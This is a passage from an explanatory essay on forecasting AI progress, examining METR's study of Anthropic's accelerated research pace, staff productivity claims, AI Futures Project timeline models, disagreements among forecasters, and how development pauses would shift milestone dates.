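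The delay explanation is also incomplete. It gives no reason why progress would speed up again after the new method has spread through the lab, and METR lists signs that some of Anthropic's growth rates have recently risen further. METR also had data, which readers cannot see, on how much the company's pretraining and reinforcement learning had each improved. Those data would help distinguish a late breakthrough from broad assistance by AI. As dprkay noticed, the public version redacts one Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation, describing it only as a "non-AI factor". Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed.

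The evidence that Anthropic has accelerated is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence for what caused it. A forecaster who relies only on public information has good reason to put AI's share below 80%, but one who trusts METR's judgement of the hidden data can reasonably use METR's figure.

### Why staff report a twelvefold gain

In October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that with Claude Mythos 5. Simple arithmetic partly explains why these estimates are so much higher than the twofold speedup in the company's progress.

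Suppose 55% of the work behind a new model goes 12 times faster and the rest takes as long as before. The whole then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or 0.496 of the original time, so it goes about twice as fast. If only 46% of the work went 12 times faster, the whole would go about 1.7 times as fast, which is the speedup METR guesses is due to AI. The slow part might include training runs, meetings about what to build next, and waiting for results.

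On this account, making staff even faster at the same 55% of the work would barely speed up the lab. When they were only six times as fast at that work, the lab would already have been going 1.85 times as fast as before. If they became infinitely fast at it, the lab would go only 2.2 times as fast. Progress could speed up much more only if AI also shortened the other 45%.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a similar gain for individuals by a different route. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic study or see the unredacted version. Her argument has three steps:

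- Overall progress combines better algorithms with more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She uses 2 to 3 times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain.
- Algorithms improve through both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or 4- to 9-fold.
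- Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so labour must keep rising to hold the new pace. After several months, she thinks, the necessary gain may be about tenfold.

The first step is correct if algorithms supply between half and two-thirds of normal progress. If they supply half, they contribute 0.5 to an overall pace of 1. To raise the pace to 2, they must contribute 1.5, which is three times as much.

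The second step depends on how well labour can replace experiments. If labour has a weight of only about a third, as Ho and Whitfill's estimates of research spending imply, the required gain is the cube of the factor instead of the square. For the AI-caused pace of 1.7, the gain would be roughly 9- to 15-fold. If labour and experiments are also strong complements, with the ρ of −0.4 that Erdil and Barnett took from factories, the range rises to about 36- to 320-fold. Nobody at Anthropic claims a gain that large. So if METR is right about both the pace and its cause, the strictest version of the compute bottleneck is probably wrong. It could still be right if AI has also let Anthropic get more out of each experiment, or if the company's experiment compute grew unusually fast.

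A single observation of a doubled research pace fits both Cotra's version and the simple calculation, but the two lead to different forecasts. In Cotra's version, every further rise in labour continues to speed up research, and a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In the simple calculation, 45% of the work never gets faster, so the lab is already close to its maximum pace.

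The close match between Cotra's tenfold estimate and the staff's twelvefold one is weaker support than it appears, because the staff figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. METR treated the answers as very loose evidence. A few very high guesses can also raise the average. If nine people answer 3 and one answers 93, the average is 12.

Staff may also count work they would not otherwise have done. Brinsa reports that an Anthropic researcher told METR that needing a day or two of programming per idea used to deter people from some experiments, and that with AI they now test many more ideas. Someone who tests twelve ideas in the time one used to take has done twelve times as much work by one measure, but the gain in useful results is much smaller if people previously picked the most promising idea to test.

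METR raised related objections to an earlier Anthropic survey in its May 2026 review of the company's February risk report. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that in its own research it had struggled to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Records of code give a less subjective measure. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents alone must have made researchers at least twice as productive, under every standard economic model he tried (Kwa, 2026). In one simple case, where coding has a weight of a third in research output, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or twice the output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI wrote most of the code.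 If half of the new lines are padding, the same formula gives only about 1.6 times the output. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree.

In the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, research effort would have had to rise by about the same factor, 12, for the software feedback loop to sustain itself over a gain of 16 ECI points. The Slack answers do not show that Anthropic has met that requirement. They describe a newer model, and the requirement rises with capability, reaching about 30-fold for a model 22 points above the starting point. They also measure individual output, not total research effort.

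### What the redactions hide

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The missing material includes most of the reasoning behind the 80% and the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

The second omission matters as much for forecasts as the first. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. If that is right, a shortage of chips is less likely to hold up a lab with many agents soon. But METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and it is not confident in its assessment. Without the analysis, outsiders cannot tell whether more information would have changed the assessment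 again.

METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to fit it together. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

We have some indirect evidence of what the hidden material contains. Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, because diminishing returns and the dependence on compute made one unlikely. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. People who change their minds after seeing private data have presumably seen something persuasive. But the team worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration and who supplied much of the analysis, so its judgement is not entirely independent of theirs.

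Anthropic's interests are mixed. It was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and evidence of fast progress could attract investors. But it had just called for the industry to slow down, and in August it had published a lower estimate than METR's. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who defended the redactions, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the same statement, reproduced by ETV Bharat, he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stands against its safety policy.

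### Anthropic's own measurements

The factor of two matters in practice because Anthropic uses it in its safety policy. Since July 2026, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy has included a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automated research is a plausible cause.

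In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version, which Brinsa describes, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

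METR said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

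Anthropic's share-sale filing, published the same week as METR's study, states that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's figures alone are not enough to tell whether it has, because the policy and the study use different baselines. The policy compares today's pace with the fastest sustained rate of the earlier period, while METR compares it with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, a period METR suspects was slow. A pace 1.9 times that average could be well short of twice the earlier peak. But the policy also counts progress the company expects, so a lab whose pace is still rising could meet the threshold before its past scores show a doubling.

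The published estimates rose during the autumn. Zvi notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's study, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. The Haiku 5.5 card then gave 1.7. This is a short series from one company, and part of the increase comes from adding new models to the same calculation. The estimates would rise like this if the pace were still increasing, but also if the first estimates were cautious.

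Anthropic also has an automation index, which measures how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The company reported in September that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The index relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may judge the difficulty or importance of tasks differently than its researchers would.

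Even if the index is accurate, the work Claude led cannot by itself account for a doubled pace. If that 26% of the work had taken no time and the rest had gone at its old speed, the work overall would have gone 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The rest of the acceleration would have to come from work that people lead with AI's help, or from causes other than AI. This agrees with what Anthropic's staff told METR, that most of the benefit so far comes from assistance.

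The index rose 26-fold between February and August, much faster than the pace of progress. Todd has extrapolated the index to mid-2027, when Claude would lead most of the company's research. But labs are likely to start by handing over the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, so the share of tasks done by AI could rise quickly while people still do the hardest and slowest ones. In that case, extrapolating the share would give too early a date for automated research.

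### Evidence from OpenAI, Google and public models

METR's result covers well-specified tasks at one company. Naam looked instead at messy research work inside OpenAI and Google and found much slower improvement. He makes little use of Anthropic's data because, he writes, the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

Naam gives two 80% time horizons, 15 minutes on OpenAI's real tasks and about four hours as predicted from an ECI score. The second is 16 times the first, a gap of four doublings. By the usual rule of thumb, a gain of 15 ECI points a year implies that time horizons double every four months. If they do, performance on real work is about 16 months behind performance on benchmarks.

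A constant delay would not contradict METR's finding. If performance on real tasks always followed the benchmarks by 16 months, a doubled pace on the benchmarks would show up in real work in early 2027. Naam's claim that the gap is widening is more damaging. He reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicted. If that continues, benchmark scores will increasingly overstate what the models can do in a lab, and a doubled AECI slope could come with a much smaller change in useful ability.

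Four months is a short time to measure this, since the benchmark trend predicts only about one doubling in that period. Staff may also give the models harder tasks as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate for tasks of a given length. The data cover only unaided work by the models, so they are a better guide to when AI could replace researchers than to how much it helps them now.

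Naam's evidence is relevant, however, to METR's warning that the AECI favours tasks that are easy to check. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers METR's central finding significant but thinks it is unclear how well it applies to more complex work. METR's tests of public models have not resolved the question. Two weeks after the Anthropic study, Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

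Epoch AI's public index shows no second acceleration of the whole frontier in 2026. nostalgebraist describes the index's slope as roughly constant since the break in 2024. The index cannot include unreleased models, which explains some of the difference from METR's result, but not all of it, because Anthropic's break in late 2025 is visible on the public index too.

The rest is probably due to Anthropic's starting position. A company that is behind can improve twice as fast as before without moving the frontier, because the frontier is the score of the best model at any time. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic spent much of the past year catching up with OpenAI and now leads. If so, its pace should begin to show in the public data. At 15 points a year, the frontier would gain 7.5 points in six months. If Anthropic stays ahead, keeps gaining 29 points a year and keeps releasing its models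 promptly, the frontier should gain about 14.5. The two indexes have different contents, so the figures will not match exactly, but a gap of seven points is larger than the jump that made Mythos Preview stand out. Outsiders should be able to see by the middle of 2027 whether the faster pace has lasted, but they will not be able to tell from the public scores how much of it AI caused.

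## Turning the estimates into a date

To name a date for a milestone, a forecaster has to know how much further AI must improve to reach it and how fast it will improve. The first is usually harder to estimate, because nobody has yet built a system that reaches the milestone.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used quantities such as the computation a human brain performs to estimate how many operations the training would take. For comparison, GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, had taken about 10^23 operations to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Cotra then projected how soon higher spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms would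 make training transformative AI affordable.

Cotra's median in 2020 was about 2050. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) moved it to about 2040, with a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered her bar for transformative AI, thought that training on short tasks might be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected. Her new figures imply that the probability rises by nearly 4 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040, but by only 1 a year in the 2040s. That slowdown makes sense if she would take the absence of transformative AI by 2040 as a sign of some lasting obstacle.

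Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, attributes most of the error in Cotra's forecast to her estimate of algorithmic progress. In a passage quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, he writes that she came close on spending and on operations per dollar, but expected algorithms to improve 30% a year when they improved 200% a year. Her figure came mainly from one study of an image-recognition task. Later research found that the apparent rate of improvement can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task.

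The date depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. In a hypothetical case where transformative AI needs 10^12 times as much computation as GPT-3 and developers double the operations they buy each year, they would get there in 29 years (2049) if algorithms improve by 30% a year, or in 15 years (2035) if they improve by 200% a year.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part was always estimating the compute needed for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people), and that Cotra's estimate was seriously wrong. It adds that Daniel Kokotajlo reportedly used her framework in AI 2027 but replaced her biology-based estimate of the compute needed with his own.

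### The AI Futures Model up to the automated coder

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model also compares the effective compute a milestone needs with the effective compute labs have. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so a lab that uses four times as many operations, with algorithms that are twice as efficient, has eight times the effective compute. The August 2026 version converts this into ECI points, with a starting score of 161 and a starting pace of 15 points a year. The AI Futures Project admits that treating training compute as a single number "seems increasingly fraught", since labs now improve models in so many ways.

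The forecaster then has to decide how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The original version used METR's time horizon. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut the 80% horizon he required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also estimated that the horizon was doubling every four months.

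Naam gives an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. A working year of 2,000 hours is 500 times as long, or about nine doublings, which would take three years at Kokotajlo's rate. Returning to the three-year requirement would add only about six months. Whether the doublings speed up matters more. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, nine doublings take about two years, and infinitely many take only 40 months. Forecasters disagree strongly about whether this is happening.

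Partly for that reason, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to set the threshold. They prefer the one based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster a lab's engineers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the part above 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling of the part above 1 every five months, and a threshold of 20. The part above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so uplift reaches the threshold in May 2028.

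The next table keeps the threshold at 20 and varies the other two numbers.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the extra part | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |

The evidence is consistent with all of these. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. That would imply a doubling time of only about two months, but the two surveys differ. The first figure is a median for 30 heavy users of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean.

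The third method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. If an automated coder arrives when revenue is ten times today's level, it is a year away if revenue grows tenfold a year, or 15 months away if revenue grows sixfold a year, which is near the middle of the AI Futures Project's range. But revenue also depends on how many chips a lab assigns to customers and what margin it charges.

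All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the parameters for all three methods and each relies on the same projection of effective compute.

To get probabilities instead of a single date, each forecaster gives a range for every parameter. The computer draws a value from each range, simulates the years ahead and repeats this many times. The model's probability of an automated coder by a given date is the share of simulations that reach one by then. The forecasters then adjust the result by judgement. Brendan Halstead's simulations gave 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80% because he thought the model was too confident.

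### After the automated coder

Once a simulated lab no longer needs human programmers, its pace depends mostly on how quickly AI gains research taste and how much that taste speeds up research. Eli Lifland estimates that research goes about four times as fast with the best researcher's taste as with the median researcher's. In August he raised both this figure and his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves, because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. In its preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, but only on tasks whose results could be verified.

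The same update made very fast takeoffs less likely. In earlier versions, a simulated lab could benefit from a better algorithm as soon as it found one, but now it has to train a model with the algorithm first.

The model doesn't include automated chip design or production, which could speed up a slow takeoff. Halstead corrected for this by capping each simulated takeoff at a length drawn at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. He also set a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of the simulations, to allow for delays the model leaves out. These corrections are guesses, and the probabilities he published include them.

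### How the forecasts moved during 2026

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | none |
| April | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | none |
| August | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November | SAR | likely 2027 | likely 2027 | likely 2027 |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates mainly because newly tested models had continued the fast growth in time horizons. The August medians had very wide ranges. Lifland's 80% interval for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

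The November change was larger than the table suggests, because a SAR is harder to build than an automated coder. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of a SAR before 2029 at 50%. The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's simulations three months earlier had implied less than a 4% chance of a pace that high by November.

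They then estimated the date of a SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Keep only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold pace | February 2027 |

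The first four methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates could be too late. The staff reports may be too optimistic, which would make the dates that rely on them too early.

The February date comes from the full model and depends heavily on METR's estimate. If fewer than 4% of the 10,000 simulations match the observed pace, fewer than 400 remain, and they may be unusual in other ways. In the typical remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. When Lifland and colleagues also required a pace of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because growth since then had to be slower than in most of the other matching simulations.

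Their final estimate was a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also said they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors.

### What a faster pace does to the date

At a constant 1.7 times the old pace, a lab makes 1.7 × 12, or about 20, months of former progress in a year. If the extra 0.7 doubles every five months, the total is much higher:

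12 + 0.7 × (5 ÷ ln 2) × (2^(12/5) − 1) ≈ 34 months

Over the year, the lab makes 34 months' worth of progress at its old pace. It would have made 12 of those months' progress without speeding up, and the other 22 come from the growing acceleration. By the end of the year, the lab is progressing 4.7 times as fast as it used to.

How much this brings a milestone forward depends on how far away it is.

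| Distance at the old pace | Time at a constant 1.7 | Time if the extra 0.7 doubles every five months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 14 months | 10 months |
| 5 years | 35 months | 16 months |
| 10 years | 71 months | 22 months |

Moving the milestone from two years of progress away to ten delays its arrival by almost five years if the pace stays constant, but by only one year if the pace keeps growing. This is why people who expect the acceleration to continue often worry little about exactly how hard the milestone is.

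The five-month doubling time is optimistic for the overall pace. Kokotajlo estimated it for coding uplift, and faster coding adds less to overall progress when experiments need chips. If the extra 0.7 takes ten months to double, a year yields as much progress as 25 months did at the former pace. The growth also has to stop at some point, because each new generation of models takes time to train.

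### Where the forecasters disagree

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning systems much better than people at almost everything, within a year if labs did not slow down. This is close to the AI Futures Project's forecast after allowing for his somewhat harder milestone and slightly shorter period.

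Christiano expects AI labour to produce a great deal of research. In a lecture reported in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he pointed to a surge of AI results in mathematics that October and asked what would happen if machine learning saw a similar surge. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and depends more on compute, but thought the money going into automating it could make up for that. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) gives a slightly longer period, with much faster gains likely within a year or two.

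Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 a little below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if labs that made no effort to slow down had nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. METR's study did not change his view much. He wrote that he had already made his major updates because the labs had been saying the same thing about their own progress. He disagrees with the AI Futures Project in degree, mostly about how much confidence a short and noisy trend deserves.

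Naam thinks the forecasts go wrong earlier, when they convert benchmark scores into useful labour. He calculates an 80% time horizon of about 9 minutes on real tasks inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The horizons predicted from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the horizon on real work doubles every four months, labs would close the gap in 20 months, and Naam's evidence would delay a forecast by less than two years. If the horizon doubles once a year, closing the gap would take five years. The doubling time therefore matters more than the size of the gap.

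Karthik Tadepalli doubts that AI has caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli 2026), he retracts part of his earlier account, in which researchers working seven times as fast could explain a pace of about 1.6. He now calculates that a lab with such researchers would dismiss 98% of them rather than give up its AI models, whereas OpenAI's researchers said they would give up 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their compute. He converts those answers into an uplift of about 1.3 and an overall pace of 1.10 to 1.12.

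At 1.11 times the former pace, 12 months of research yield only as much progress as 13 months did before. Tadepalli thinks the true effect is larger, but well below METR's guess. He suspects that Anthropic also gave its researchers much more compute for experiments, as any lab should when its researchers become more productive. In the model he uses, doubling the growth of experiment compute would raise the pace by 24%. His comparison with OpenAI has a weakness, because its survey asked about replacing current models with GPT-5.2, and researchers might give up far more to avoid losing AI altogether.

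Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagree about the software feedback loop. Erdil doubts that better AI can keep improving itself many times over with a fixed stock of chips and real-world data. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he puts the chance of AI more capable than any human expert arriving before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. For 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

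Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. He has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities that people use at work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that this limits how productive the models are.

Panels of forecasters give later dates, partly because they answer different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May 2026, before METR's study. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it reported a median year for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records. Both medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave an 80% chance. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) of AGI by 2050.

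The institute also set a high bar for AGI. An AI had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a lab could fully automate AI research and still not meet that bar. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

As of late July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The dates are about four years apart because the two questions differ in how much an AI must be able to do.

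### From automated research to superintelligence

Turning a forecast of a SAR in 2027 into a forecast of superintelligence requires an assumption about what happens after the SAR arrives. If a forecaster gives a SAR a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI a 35% chance of arriving before 2028, this implies that TED-AI follows by the end of the year in half of the cases where a SAR arrives. If the forecaster instead gives TED-AI a 65% chance, it must follow in more than nine in ten of those cases, including many where the SAR arrives in the autumn.

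Tadepalli argues that METR's study provides no evidence that an AI excellent at AI research would soon excel in other fields, because the study covers only AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt that such an AI could soon become an excellent lawyer, manager or biologist. It might need data from those fields that nobody has collected. Tadepalli finds this plausible but hasn't studied it enough to take a firm view.

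Kokotajlo, like Tom Davidson, expects automated researchers to overcome such limits fairly quickly by finding ways for models to learn from much less experience. Erdil is less confident that better algorithms can make up for missing data.

The forecasters' own estimates of the time from full coding automation to superintelligence also differ. In February 2026 Kokotajlo's median was about a year and Lifland's was about two. In August Lifland shortened the model's takeoff to allow for AI that also speeds up chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These speedups would matter most in a slow takeoff, because new factories take years to build.

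The assumption can also greatly lower the odds. If the chance of a SAR in 2027 is 50%, and the chance that superintelligence follows within a year is 20%, the chance of both is 10%. A forecaster could therefore accept almost all of METR's study and still think superintelligence by 2028 is unlikely.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

AI 2027, published in April 2025, made enough specific predictions for its authors to score. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They raised this estimate to 75% in July, and the August update put it at roughly 70–90%.

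Individual results varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the predicted rate if the prediction comes from a typical run of the authors' model, or 0.66 times if it comes from the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

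A simple way to revise a scenario's dates is to divide the planned time to each milestone by the fraction of the planned pace at which events are running. A milestone planned for 24 months after publication would take 37 months at 65% of the pace and 32 months at 75%. In February this method gave a takeoff to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. When Lifland and Kokotajlo allowed for slower growth in training compute and staff, the range moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

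The effect of AI on research matters more for the date than any other quantity. In February it was one of the predictions furthest behind the scenario. In November, because of one new study, Lifland and colleagues calculated that it was five months ahead. AI's contribution may really have grown that fast, but estimates of it have also depended heavily on who measured it and how.

The group's forecasts have moved in both directions. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had, but by November 2026 the group had reversed much of that change. The pre-December model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder. Lifland's own median at the time was 2030, and in August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. Within three months, however, he expected a SAR in 2027. The next update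 will probably move these dates by a year or more.

Much of this movement comes from changes in the assumed rate of progress. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumed that time horizons would double every 170 days, and estimated that models would complete month-long tasks at 80% reliability in about four years, or around 2029. If time horizons doubled every four months instead, the 8.6 doublings in those four years would take less than three years and end in mid-2028.

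Anthropic's prediction of what it calls powerful AI by early 2027 will also be tested soon. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but calls it unlikely to come true.

### How pauses change the date

Most of the early dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The AI Futures Project explicitly adopted this condition in August 2026. Its researchers had not previously agreed on whether their forecasts allowed for government intervention, so the older dates are not strictly comparable with the newer ones.

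An unconditional forecast also needs the chance of a slowdown. Suppose the probability of superintelligence in the coming year is Christiano's one in three if labs don't slow down substantially and 5% if they do, and there is a 40% chance that they do. The overall probability is then 0.6 × 33% + 0.4 × 5%, or about 22%. Two people who agree completely about the technology could differ this much because they expect different things from governments and labs.

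The delay caused by a pause depends on which activities stop. If progress continues at a constant 1.7 times the old pace, a milestone that would have taken two years takes 14 months. If every lab stopped all development for a year, reaching it would take up to 26 months. The delay would probably be less than the full year, because chips bought during the pause would let labs go faster afterwards.

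Christiano proposes a narrower pause, on algorithmic progress, until labs can protect their models and research secrets. If extra compute had accounted for half the pace of progress, and labs could still train larger models, they would make as much progress during a year-long pause as they previously made in six months. The milestone would then take about 23 months, a delay of roughly eight and a half months. Shelving a finished model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, doesn't necessarily delay progress if the lab's staff can still use it for research.

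A pause by one lab has less effect. If its closest rival is two months behind and carries on, the milestone arrives at most two months later, however long the leader waits. A pause also achieves less if someone steals the leader's work and continues it. Partly for this reason, Christiano argues for pausing before the fastest progress begins. He argues that a lab with weak security could not safely stop later, because China might steal a far more powerful system and continue on its own.

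A long pause would also make the forecasts harder to judge. If labs stopped in early 2027 and no SAR appeared that year, that would not be evidence against a forecast that assumed they would continue.
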